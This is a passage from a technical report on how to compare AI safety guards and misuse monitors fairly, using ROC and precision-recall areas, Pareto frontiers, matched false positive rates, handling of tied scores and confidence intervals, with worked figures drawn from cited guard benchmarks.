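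Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always pick the best threshold. They instead set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen item and treat every balance between the two errors, with costs and prevalence combined, as equally likely. The expected loss is then 1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2 for every classifier, which gives 0.32 for guard A and 0.29 for guard B.

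AUROC can be a consistent measure of expected loss if the threshold is set by drawing a prompt at random. But a developer with a limit on false alarms would never set a threshold that way, so this result is little help to them. It is safer to read AUROC only as the chance that a system scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, an interpretation that Hand also accepts.

The argument over AUPRC is about rare positives. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argue that ROC curves can look too optimistic when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because many false alarms can still be a small FPR. They prove that, on a fixed dataset, one curve lies above another throughout a ROC plot exactly when it does so throughout a precision-recall plot. The choice of plot can therefore affect the ranking only when curves cross. In their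 example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the two areas rank the curves in opposite orders by wide margins. One curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has 0.875 and 0.038.

Davis and Goadrich also warn against joining points on a precision-recall plot with straight lines, although this is valid on a ROC plot. For one classifier with a single real operating point, the straight-line method gave an AUPRC of 0.50 when the correct figure was 0.031. The same error could greatly inflate the AUPRC of a guard with only a few distinct scores.

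McDermott and colleagues reject the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They found the claim in 424 papers, many of which credit it to Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the precision-recall curve but not the area under it. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody has a particular use in mind or when misses are especially serious, and AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

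In one simulation, 5% of the examples in one group and 1% in another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the version with the best overall AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives, but the effect grew as the shares diverged. A developer who selects a multilingual guard by its overall AUPRC might therefore neglect languages in which harmful prompts are rarer.

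McDermott and colleagues' advice suggests using AUPRC for a guard that must keep false alarms low, but guards A and B show that this works only if the test set's prevalence is realistic. A partial area up to the highest acceptable FPR does not require realistic prevalence. Publishing the curve itself is better still, because readers can then compare guards at their own FPR limits.

### Systems with only a few settings

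Many systems have no full ROC curve. A refusing model gives one operating point, a guard with a strict and a loose mode gives two, and Azure's four severity labels give three nontrivial ones. One operating point Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier.

Among the four dedicated guards in Hu's comparison, WildGuard dominates Aegis at their default settings because it catches more harmful items and flags fewer harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma catch fewer harmful items than WildGuard but also flag fewer harmless ones, so all three are on the Pareto frontier.

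A system can be on the Pareto frontier and still never be the best choice. Suppose a guard has an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 60% under a strict definition of harm, and an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80% under a looser one. Using each definition on a random half of the items gives an expected FPR of 6% and a TPR of 70%. Other proportions give other points on the straight line between the two. Neither definition alone dominates a rival with an FPR of 6% and a TPR of 68%, but the even mixture does.

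The convex hull is the upper boundary of what such mixtures can reach. It includes the points for flagging nothing and flagging everything. Provost and Fawcett prove that, whatever the costs and prevalence, some point on the hull has the lowest expected cost.

ShieldGemma narrowly fails this test in Hu's data. Running Llama Guard 3 on a random 79% of items and letting the rest through unchecked would match ShieldGemma's FPR of 3.8% and catch about 52% of harmful items, compared with ShieldGemma's 49.8%. This two-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the data included only about 700 harmful items, and ShieldGemma might do better at another threshold.

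Few services would want to choose settings at random, because a user could resubmit a blocked prompt until the more lenient setting came up. The hull is more useful as a standard that a new system should beat. Davis and Goadrich add that researchers should choose the settings using separate tuning data, not the test results.

### Choosing a point with cost lines

To choose between points on the hull, a user has to state the prevalence π, the cost m of a miss and the cost f of a false alarm. The expected cost per item is then:

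π × (1 − TPR) × m + (1 − π) × FPR × f

On a ROC plot, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with this slope:

(1 − π) × f / (π × m)

Higher lines mean lower costs, so the best point is where the highest line of that slope touches the hull.

If 5% of items are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cost lines have a slope of 0.95 / (0.05 × 10), or 1.9. Moving from the 2% setting above to the 10% setting adds 20 points of TPR for 8 points of FPR, a slope of 2.5. That is steeper than the cost lines, so the move is worthwhile. If a miss is only five times as bad, the cost lines have a slope of 3.8 and the 2% setting is better. The two settings are equally good when a miss is 7.6 times as bad.

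Users who can't say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can often still give a range. If they are confident that a miss is at least ten times as bad, they can choose the 10% setting.

### A real pair that neither side wins

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, a system that checks an AI research agent's work at four stages, from the user's query to the final report. The researchers kept the agent's own model fixed and tried three OpenAI models, all since superseded, as the checker. They tested the system on 828 queries, 200 of which were safe.

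| Guard model | Risky queries blocked or revised | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.53% | 5.90% |
| o4-mini | 53.73% | 6.51% |
| GPT-4o | 53.61% | 3.73% |

GPT-5 dominates o4-mini, the paper's default guard, on the two error rates. But the reports produced with o4-mini as the guard had the best overall quality score, so o4-mini is no longer dominated if quality counts as a third criterion.

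Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4o dominates the other. GPT-5 stops 8.92 points more of the risky queries and refuses 2.17 points more of the safe ones, so the line between the two models on a ROC plot has a slope of 4.1. If 5% of queries are risky, GPT-5 is the better choice when a miss is more than 4.6 times as bad as an over-refusal. If 1% are risky, a miss has to be more than 24 times as bad.

As with Llama Guard 2 and 3 on HarmBench, we can't tell from the data whether GPT-5 is the better classifier or just stricter. The two models could lie on the same ROC curve, and a stricter prompt might move GPT-4o to GPT-5's position. The "risky" label is also broad. Of the 628 risky queries, 208 are malformed, noisy or require too much computing, so a user who cares only about harmful content would need separate results for the other 420.

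The rates themselves are also in some doubt. Huang and colleagues define them as shares of the risky and the safe queries respectively, but none of the six figures corresponds to a whole number of queries out of 628 or 200. All six correspond to whole numbers out of 830, which is close to the size of the full benchmark. If they are actually shares of all queries, GPT-5 stops about 82% of risky queries and refuses about 24% of safe ones, and GPT-4o stops 71% and refuses 15%. GPT-5 would still dominate o4-mini, but the break-even point against GPT-4o at 5% prevalence would rise from 4.6 to about 14.5.

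### Points from different datasets

Operating points from several papers don't form a valid Pareto frontier if the systems judged different items, because the position of each point then depends on how hard its dataset was.

A Pareto plot can mislead when its points come from different test sets. Chegini and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model, with reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, on nine safety test sets. The model had a TPR of 88.4% and an FPR of 6.7% on ToxicChat, and a TPR of 89.0% and an FPR of 44.1% on HarmBench. If someone plotted all nine results as though they came from nine guards, only the ToxicChat and XSTest points would be on the Pareto frontier, and the other seven would wrongly look like worse guards.

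The mix of topics within a benchmark can have a similar effect. With DeepSeek-v3 as the agent's model, DeepResearchGuard's reported over-refusal rate ranged from 2.58% on health queries to 22.01% on security queries. Two systems that behave identically on each topic could therefore get very different overall rates if they were tested on benchmarks with different proportions of security queries. A comparison across several datasets should test every system on all of them, and either plot each dataset separately or average the rates with the same weights for every system.

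## Matching the false positive rate

The most direct way to keep differences in strictness from affecting a comparison is to set every system to the same false positive rate and compare how many harmful items each one catches. A system then gains no advantage from a well-chosen default threshold, and the ranking can be the reverse of the one at default settings.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a maximum FPR α, the largest share of harmless items that any system may flag. The researcher then runs every system on the same n harmless items and sorts each system's scores from highest to lowest. Each system may flag at most k = αn of these items, rounded down, so its threshold goes just above the score in position k + 1. The share of harmful items that score above this threshold is the system's TPR at α FPR.

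With 800 harmless items and a maximum false positive rate of 1%, each system may wrongly flag up to eight items. Suppose the ninth-highest harmless score is 0.93 for one guard and 0.41 for another. Setting each guard's threshold just above that score makes the two equally strict on these items, even though the thresholds are very different. If the first guard then catches 110 of 200 harmful items (55%) and the second catches 124 (62%), the second is better at this false positive rate.

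Only the order of the scores matters. Adding a constant to all of a guard's logit differences moves its threshold by the same amount and leaves the TPR unchanged. If Nvidia's Permissive guard is its Defensive guard with a constant subtracted, the two will get identical results. The share of harmful items in the test set has no effect either. Ideally the threshold comes from harmless items outside the test set, but most of the published figures below appear to use the test items.

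### Why the false positive rate, and what else could be equal

False alarms usually set the practical limit on a guard, because almost all traffic is harmless and a service can block or review only a little of it. A developer can also set the threshold without any harmful examples. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that, for monitors of AI agents, a threshold chosen on harmless traffic fixes the false positive rate however common misuse is. Harmful examples are scarcer and change as attackers adapt, so it makes sense to fix the false positive rate and measure the catch rate.

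Under other rules, a different system can rank first. The table shows four of these rules applied to the invented guards A and B, whose ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 9%.

| Matching rule | Guard A | Guard B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal FPR of 1% | TPR 50% | TPR 20% | A |
| Equal TPR of 80% | FPR 20% | FPR 12.5% | B |
| 1% of all traffic flagged, with 1 item in 1,000 harmful | TPR 48% | TPR 20% | A |
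| Same costs, with 5% harmful and a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm | cost of 198 per 1,000 items | cost of 215 per 1,000 items | A |

Matching systems at equal TPR suits a service that must catch a stated share of harmful items. Research on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data normally reports FPR at 95% TPR, as Chegini and colleagues note. The weakness of matching at 95% TPR is that the threshold depends on the hardest 5% of harmful items, some of which may be mislabelled.

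Setting each system's threshold to flag the same share of live traffic suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. It needs no labels, since the developer can set the threshold by counting flags. When harm is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the rule gives almost the same threshold as an FPR budget. The rule works poorly on benchmarks where harmful items are common. If half the items are harmful and a guard may flag only 10% of all items, even a perfect guard has a TPR of 20%.

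Equal cost is the most complete rule because it lets each guard use the threshold that minimizes its cost, but it also requires the most assumptions. In the table, doubling the cost of a miss would make B the better guard, with a cost of 240 versus 348. An FPR budget requires only one number, which an operator can usually supply.

### Reasoning helps accuracy and hurts recall at 1%

*Reasoning's Razor*, by Chegini and colleagues at Apple, is the best demonstration of the method so far. They tested whether a guard does better if it writes out its reasoning before its verdict. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 128,000 labelled examples that included reasoning. They also tested eight models without safety fine-tuning, from Llama 3 1B to QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason by default. Every model classified the examples in nine test sets, four of prompts and five of responses, once with reasoning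 and once without.

To get a score, the researchers supplied the opening of the answer up to the verdict word and applied the two-token formula there. With reasoning on, they did this after the model had finished reasoning. The scores from the two modes are therefore the same kind of number. These are the averages for the fine-tuned guard:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
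| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| TPR at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |

At its default threshold, the reasoning guard catches 76.9% of harmful items and flags 15.3% of harmless ones. When the threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless items, it catches 13.8% of harmful ones, and turning the reasoning off nearly triples that share. A buyer who saw only the recall and the higher accuracy at the default threshold would probably choose the guard with reasoning on, even if they could tolerate only a 1% false positive rate.

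Reasoning also lowered TPR at 1% FPR for all eight other models, though it raised average accuracy for six of them. The drop in TPR was small for Qwen2.5 14B, from 32.6% to 30.4%, and large for QwQ-32B, from 31.7% to 8.1%.

Chegini and colleagues' safety results are less favorable to reasoning than their conclusion that it performs better at looser false positive budgets. For five of the eight models they also report TPR at 15% FPR, a very lax budget, and even there the version without reasoning has a higher average TPR for four models and the same average for the fifth. Llama 3 1B's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8% with reasoning, while its AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.733. If reasoning improves accuracy but not the ordering of the scores, much of the gain probably comes from shifting scores relative to the 0.5 threshold, and changing the threshold could have achieved that without reasoning.

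Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B moved accuracy and TPR at 1% FPR in opposite directions, so a developer who needed few false alarms would have misjudged the training by relying on accuracy. With reasoning on, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.9 points and cut TPR at 1% FPR by 15.7 points. With reasoning off, it cut accuracy by 3.1 points and raised TPR at 1% FPR by 8.2 points.

The averages combine results from nine test sets, each with its own threshold at 1% FPR, but a deployed guard normally has one threshold for everything. The comparison between the two modes is still fair, but neither 13.8% nor 40.0% is a forecast of what a guard would catch with a single threshold.

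### Confident mistakes

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to extreme scores. With reasoning, the fine-tuned guard gave most items a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many it misclassified. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the mistakes were less confident.

Extreme scores are a problem only when they place harmless items level with or above the most obviously harmful ones. At 1% FPR, a handful of such harmless items is enough to force the threshold above most of the harmful items. For example, on XSTest responses, the fine-tuned guard with reasoning caught 97.4% of harmful responses at its default threshold but none at 1% FPR. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at 1% FPR.

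To see how the model's confidence builds, the researchers cut off its reasoning after each token and read the unsafe score. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the score rose from 9% to 99%. The average score across all the false alarms also rose steadily as the model reasoned. Some of that rise is expected, because an item counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 50%. The continued rise to near certainty is more telling, because the threshold doesn't require it.

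Reasoning can still remove more false alarms than it creates. In one test with Llama 3 8B, it corrected 705 of the 1,095 harmless items that the model had wrongly flagged and introduced 63 new errors. This is a clear improvement at the default threshold, but the result at 1% FPR depends on how confident the model is about the errors that remain.

Two remedies helped somewhat. The first was telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, which raised its TPR at 1% FPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning on. Making the model more lenient would not by itself have changed its TPR at a fixed FPR, so the instruction must also have changed the order of the scores. The second was averaging the scores obtained with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues say that this consistently matches or beats the better mode, but that is slightly overstated. For Qwen2.5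 32B on the safety sets, the average had a TPR of 33.0% at 1% FPR, against 36.1% without reasoning.

The paper found an exception outside moderation, when it tested whether models can detect answers that their source documents don't support. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without. Reasoning had already brought its default FPR down to 2.4%, so meeting the 1% limit required removing only a few more false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 and K2-Think, the other two models trained to reason, also did much better with reasoning on this set. Lynx 8B, a model fine-tuned for the task, did worse, at 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without. Reasoning can therefore help at strict FPR limits when it eliminates nearly all the false alarms, but a developer has to test whether it does.

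### Tied scores and unreachable budgets

The procedure assumes that some threshold brings the FPR close to the limit. Suppose a guard gives its top score of 1.00 to 18 of 1,000 harmless items and to 300 of 500 harmful ones. Because no threshold can separate tied items, the guard flags either nothing or at least 1.8% of the harmless items. Under the usual rule of "at most 1%", its TPR is therefore zero. Flagging a random ten-eighteenths of the tied items would give an expected TPR of 33% at exactly 1% FPR, and flagging all of them gives a TPR of 60% at 1.8% FPR. A paper that reports only the zero makes the guard seem unable to detect harm, when its scores are just too coarse for a threshold near 1% FPR.

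Scores are often coarse when a model outputs its confidence as text. Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared this verbalised score with one from the token probabilities, using the same prompt for both.

| QwQ-32B, average TPR at 1% FPR | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score from token probabilities | 16.8% | 30.6% |
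| Score the model states | 15.5% | 10.0% |

The token and verbalised scores mostly rank items alike, with average rank correlations above 0.8. But without reasoning, the verbalised score caught nothing at 1% FPR on five of the nine test sets. On XSTest, one of those five, the token score caught 94.9%. Chegini and colleagues attribute the difference to the model using only a few confidence values. With reasoning, the two scores end up nearly level, mainly because reasoning hurts the token score, though it also seems to help the verbalised score.

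Token probabilities can have the same problem if they are extreme enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (July 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL, a guard for text and images, were at zero or one. The paper introduces an alternative, ResponseGuard, which gives its verdict in a single pass and has almost the same F1 on responses (77.3 against 76.6). ResponseGuard's scores are spread out and fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 4.3 points between confidence and accuracy, so its developer can adjust the threshold much more finely.

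This isn't yet evidence that ResponseGuard is better at a low false positive rate, because the paper reports GuardReasoner-VL's steep loss of recall at 1% FPR but gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard. In a separate test that rechecked each answer after every sentence, ResponseGuard at a threshold of 0.5 interrupted 95% of harmful answers and 28.5% of harmless ones. Its recall could also be much lower at 1% FPR.

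Pramod and colleagues report unreachable budgets more openly. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, and it counts a transcript as flagged if any message reaches the threshold. If more than 10% of the harmless transcripts share a monitor's top score, the monitor can't meet the benchmark's 10% budget, so they report the lowest FPR it can reach. That was 63% for a monitor built on Google's Gemma 4, on a part of the benchmark where the harmless transcripts contain malicious instructions that the agent ignores. The monitor rated the instructions rather than the agent's behavior.

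A monitor may also have no threshold that comes close to the budget without exceeding it. Claude Haiku 4.5, as a monitor in the same benchmark, gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10. In one setup, a threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so the 10% budget required a threshold of 10. Haiku then caught 55% of the harmful transcripts, while Gemma 4 caught 95% with the same instructions. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.946 and 0.953. Most of the gap in recall is probably due to unmatched false positive rates, since Haiku was at 0% and Gemma was allowed up to 10%.

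Researchers can often avoid ties. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers per message from the models they ran themselves, which gave scores in steps of 0.2 instead of 1. For token scores, storing the difference between the two logits helps, because differences of 6 and 12 both become 1.00 as probabilities rounded to two decimals. Counting the distinct scores is also a useful check. When one model in the benchmark used up its output limit on reasoning before giving a score, its number of distinct values fell from 303 to 10 and its AUROC fell to 0.5. If ties remain, the paper should report the FPR that each system actually reached.

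### The budget can decide the winner

Matching the FPR removes each developer's choice of threshold, but somebody still has to choose the budget. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, were early to publish results at several budgets. They pooled public test sets and compared IBM's two Granite Guardian 3.0 models with seven rivals. These are five of the nine guards:

| Guard | Recall at default | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
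|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 73.5% | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 74.7% | 50.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.7% | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard | 53.3% | 61.7% | 22.4% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 29.5% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 4.9% |

At default settings, the smaller Granite model has the highest recall of the nine guards, 45 points above ShieldGemma 27B. At 1% FPR the two are about level, so the gap at default settings mostly reflects strictness. The smaller Granite model is still ahead at 10% FPR, however.

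The top-ranked guard also changes with the false positive rate. Granite 8B leads at 10%, Llama Guard 3 8B at 1%, and Granite 8B again at 0.1%. The 0.1% result is fragile because 0.1% of roughly 6,500 harmless items is only about six false alarms. At 10% and 1%, the two guards are only a few points apart, so a developer could reasonably treat them as equals. Matching the false positive rate also doesn't correct for every difference in setup. Padhi and colleagues asked ShieldGemma only about "Dangerous Content", which probably reduced its recall on other kinds of harm.

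The ranking can reverse within a narrow range of false positive rates. On the Aegis prompts, Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned guard caught 22.4% with reasoning and 53.4% without at 1% FPR. At 3% both versions caught 56.0%, and at 5% the version with reasoning led 73.7% to 61.6%. A paper could accurately report either version as better by choosing 1% or 5%.

The usual reply is that the researcher should base the budget on the intended use and fix it before seeing any results. That works for a company choosing a guard for its own product. Published benchmarks have many readers, so they should report results at several budgets, as Padhi and colleagues did, or show the low-FPR part of the curve. If one system leads at every budget a reader might accept, the choice of budget doesn't affect which system ranks first.

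Comparing systems at a single false positive budget can still show more than AUROC does. On harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking steps, Pramod and colleagues found similar AUROCs for Llama Guard 4 (0.913) and Qwen3Guard (0.897). At 10% FPR, however, Llama Guard 4 caught 83.4% of attacks and Qwen3Guard caught 69.3%. A team that could review a tenth of its harmless traffic would therefore miss almost twice as many attacks with Qwen3Guard. The result depends partly on the researchers' decision to add half of Qwen3Guard's probability for "controversial" to its unsafe score. A 10% budget is also loose for most products, but they chose it because many of their other monitors had no usable threshold at 2%.

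Not all newer comparisons match false positive rates. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a paper on a small safety classifier, tested a later IBM model, Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, on 532 BeaverTails items labelled safe. The paper reported that Granite Guardian flagged 54.9% of them and Semalith flagged 47.4%. Both rates are far above any false positive budget discussed here, and they don't show which model would catch more harm if both had to stay under 1%.

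### One percent of which harmless items?

An FPR budget is meaningful only for a particular set of harmless items. Many safety benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about killing a computer process. A guard set to flag 1% of those prompts will flag a far smaller share of ordinary requests. Suppose such prompts make up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, and the guard flags 1% of them and 0.05% of everything else. Its FPR on live traffic is then about 0.06%, roughly one-seventeenth of the 1% the operator wanted, and its TPR at that threshold will look needlessly low.

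The error can go the other way when the harmless items are too easy. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds at 10% FPR on ordinary harmless transcripts, then applied them to transcripts in which the agent refuses as soon as it would have to do something harmful. Llama Guard 4 flagged 31% of these and Qwen3Guard 36%. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. An operator looking for malicious users might want them, so whether a transcript counts as harmless depends on what the guard is for.

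Wrong labels are another danger, especially at strict FPR limits. If 20 of 1,000 items labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect guard would rank those 20 above the other 980. At 1% FPR, which allows ten false alarms, its threshold would fall in the middle of the 20, and if they resembled the other harmful items, its measured TPR would be about 50%. A low TPR at 1% FPR can therefore result from labelling errors. The best safeguard is to have people reread the highest-scoring items labelled harmless for each system, which takes little time because there are so few.

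Because the FPR depends on the harmless items used to measure it, a developer should set the threshold on harmless traffic like their own, and a benchmark should report ordinary and tricky items separately. Default thresholds are not a better basis for comparison, since their FPRs vary with the harmless items too.

### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

Even at a false positive rate of 1%, most flags can be wrong when harmful prompts are rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, a guard with a TPR of 90% at 1% FPR catches 900 of them and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same TPR, the FPR would have to be about 0.09%.

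A 1% FPR is surely too high a limit for comparing guards that automatically ban users, but a lower limit means catching fewer harmful prompts. If Granite Guardian 3.0 8B performed on this traffic as it did on Padhi and colleagues' test sets, it would catch 290 harmful prompts at 1% FPR and raise 9,990 false alarms. At 0.1%, it would raise only 999 false alarms but catch just 72 harmful prompts, and still only 7% of its flags would be correct. Those test sets are probably harder than real traffic and the model is two years old, so a current guard may do much better. The operator would have to test it at 0.1%, because its performance there can't be inferred from results at 1%.

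Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check, the first guard is useful because it reduces the number of prompts needing that check from a million to about 11,000. A second check that kept 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms would leave 810 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so 62% would be correct. In practice, the second check may misjudge some of the same prompts as the first, which would make it less effective than this.

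Guards can still be compared when precision is low. At a given prevalence and FPR, the guard with the higher TPR also has the higher precision, so a matched comparison ranks guards correctly on both. On the same million prompts, Chegini and colleagues' average rates at 1% FPR would give 138 correct flags with reasoning and 400 without, with 9,990 false alarms in each case.

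## Choosing the matched threshold and its margin of error

Comparing systems at a matched false positive rate requires estimating each system's threshold from a sample of harmless items and its true positive rate from a sample of harmful ones. Both estimates vary from sample to sample, and with only a few hundred items the variation can be large enough to change the ranking. If researchers choose the threshold using the test items, they also bias the result in the system's favor.

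### Why a threshold from the test items flatters the system

Suppose a researcher has 100 harmless test items and allows one false alarm. They set the threshold just above the second-highest score, so the FPR on these items is exactly 1%. A new harmless item is equally likely to land in any of 101 places in the ranking, and the guard flags it if it lands in the top two. The expected FPR on new items is therefore 2/101, or about 2%, twice the rate measured on the test items.

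Allowing k false alarms among n harmless items gives an expected false positive rate of (k + 1)/(n + 1). With eight false alarms among 800 items, the expected rate is 1.12%, compared with an observed rate of 1%, so the bias is small on a large test set.

Performance is overstated even more when a researcher picks the threshold with the best overall result, because that choice also takes advantage of chance variation among the harmful items. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in medicine in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated the pool as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of four sizes and, in each one, picked the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR).

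When simulated studies of 100 people each chose their own cutoff, they overestimated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. The bias was 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. The best cutoff for the population was 8, but the smallest studies chose cutoffs ranging from 2 to 21. When every study used a cutoff of 8, the bias almost vanished. Only a tenth of the participants had major depression, so a study of 100 people had about ten cases. A guard benchmark with few harmful items has the same weakness.

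If researchers set every system's threshold by the same rule on the same test items, all the systems benefit by similar amounts and their ranking may well stay the same. The comparison becomes unfair when researchers fit one system's threshold to the test items but leave the others at thresholds their developers set earlier.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

The remedy is to set aside some labelled items, choose each threshold on them, and leave it unchanged for the test. The researcher then reports the FPR on the test items beside the target. For example, *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* set thresholds for a 5% FPR on the training part of the image benchmark UnsafeBench. On the test part, the three scoring methods had average FPRs of 5.4% to 6.0%, slightly above the target.

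Choosing the threshold on separate data removes the bias in the test result, but the threshold still depends on which items were sampled. If a researcher sets a threshold that allows eight false alarms among 800 harmless items, its true FPR will be between about 0.5% and 2.0% for 95% of possible samples. Allowing seven would lower the average true FPR to 1%, but the true FPR would still exceed 1% for about 45% of samples. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a study of how much training text language models memorize, makes the same point about its own thresholds. Its certified FPR of 0.02% is an average over possible control samples, and the true rate is at or below that figure for only 63% of them.

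The achieved FPR has to come from counting the harmless items that were flagged. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reanalysed DonkeyRail, a public classifier that flags an AI agent's reply if it resembles the retrieved text too closely. The original code reported error rates at a threshold of 0.5 for 21 versions of the classifier. When 0.5 wasn't one of the thresholds on the ROC curve, the code interpolated between the FPRs at the thresholds on either side. For one version, this gave an FPR of 50.0%, but Xiao counted 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items, which is 1.5%.

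That version is a decision tree with a single split, so it can give only two scores. Any threshold between them flags only the high-scoring items, for an FPR of 1.5%, while a threshold at the lower score flags everything, for an FPR of 100%. Since 0.5 is roughly midway between the two scores, the code returned a figure roughly midway between the two rates.

Direct counting changed the TPR or FPR of all 21 versions but not their AUROC. The error was small for a version with many distinct scores (2.2% instead of 1.9%). The interpolated rates would describe a random mixture of two settings, not a guard with one fixed threshold.

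### How many harmless items are enough

Five false alarms among 500 harmless items give an observed FPR of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Two guards with this same result could easily have true FPRs that differ by a factor of two or three.

A result of zero is also uncertain. If a guard's true FPR were 3%, it would get through 100 harmless items without a false alarm 4.8% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). None in 100 is therefore compatible with an FPR of nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit after n items without an error is about 3/n, and the number of such items needed to show that the FPR is below α is:

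n = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 299 items for an FPR of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. If the guard makes some errors, the test has to be larger:

| To show an FPR below | No false alarms | One false alarm | Five false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 items | 95 items | 210 items |
| 1% | 300 items | 475 items | 1,050 items |
| 0.1% | 3,000 items | 4,750 items | 10,500 items |

The six or so false alarms behind Granite Guardian's result at 0.1% FPR give a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.2%.

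These figures hold only if the items are independent, and benchmark items often aren't. Xiao's 192 legitimate replies came from only 24 request templates. DonkeyRail flagged 70 of the replies, or 36%. Treating the replies as independent would give an interval of about 30% to 43%. Xiao resampled whole templates instead and got 22% to 52%, about as wide as the interval from 40 independent replies would be.

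A small error in the FPR can hide a large difference in the TPR. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chat model's safety training. One detector, MTK, compares the chat model's internal activations with those for known benign and malicious prompts. Running on Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. The 5.4% comes from 27 false alarms among 500 prompts, and its 95% interval is about 3.6% to 7.8%, which includes 7.6%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether a detector with a true FPR of 5% would catch none of these attacks, a tenth of them or, if chance shifted the threshold slightly, all of them. Plotting the TPR over the whole interval would show this uncertainty.

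### Intervals for the difference between two systems

The TPR has its own margin of error, and the useful margin in a comparison is the one on the difference between the two TPRs. In the matching example, the two guards caught 110 and 124 of the same 200 harmful items at 1% FPR, a difference of seven percentage points. If they had been tested on separate samples of that size, the difference would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

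Because both guards judged the same items, only the items on which they disagree affect the difference between their TPRs. If the second guard alone caught 22 items and the first alone caught 8, the second guard's TPR is seven points higher, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points, and the second guard is probably better. If the counts were 47 and 33, the difference would still be seven points, but the interval would run from about −2 to 16. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two TPRs.

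A paired bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two systems on almost any measure. The researcher samples examples from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, then calculates the difference between the two systems on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

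*Prompt-Induced Score Variance* used 10,000 draws to compare two ways of scoring images. One used a single prompt chosen for the 5% FPR target, and the other averaged the scores from 15 rewordings. On UnsafeBench, the single prompt's TPR was 1.0 point higher (interval 0.02 to 1.9). On HoliSafe-Bench, the averaged scores had a TPR 5.1 points higher (4.5 to 5.8), but their FPR was also 1.2 points higher (0.8 to 1.6), so some of the TPR lead came from a looser setting. When the paper matched both methods at exactly 5% FPR on HoliSafe-Bench, the lead was 1.3 points.

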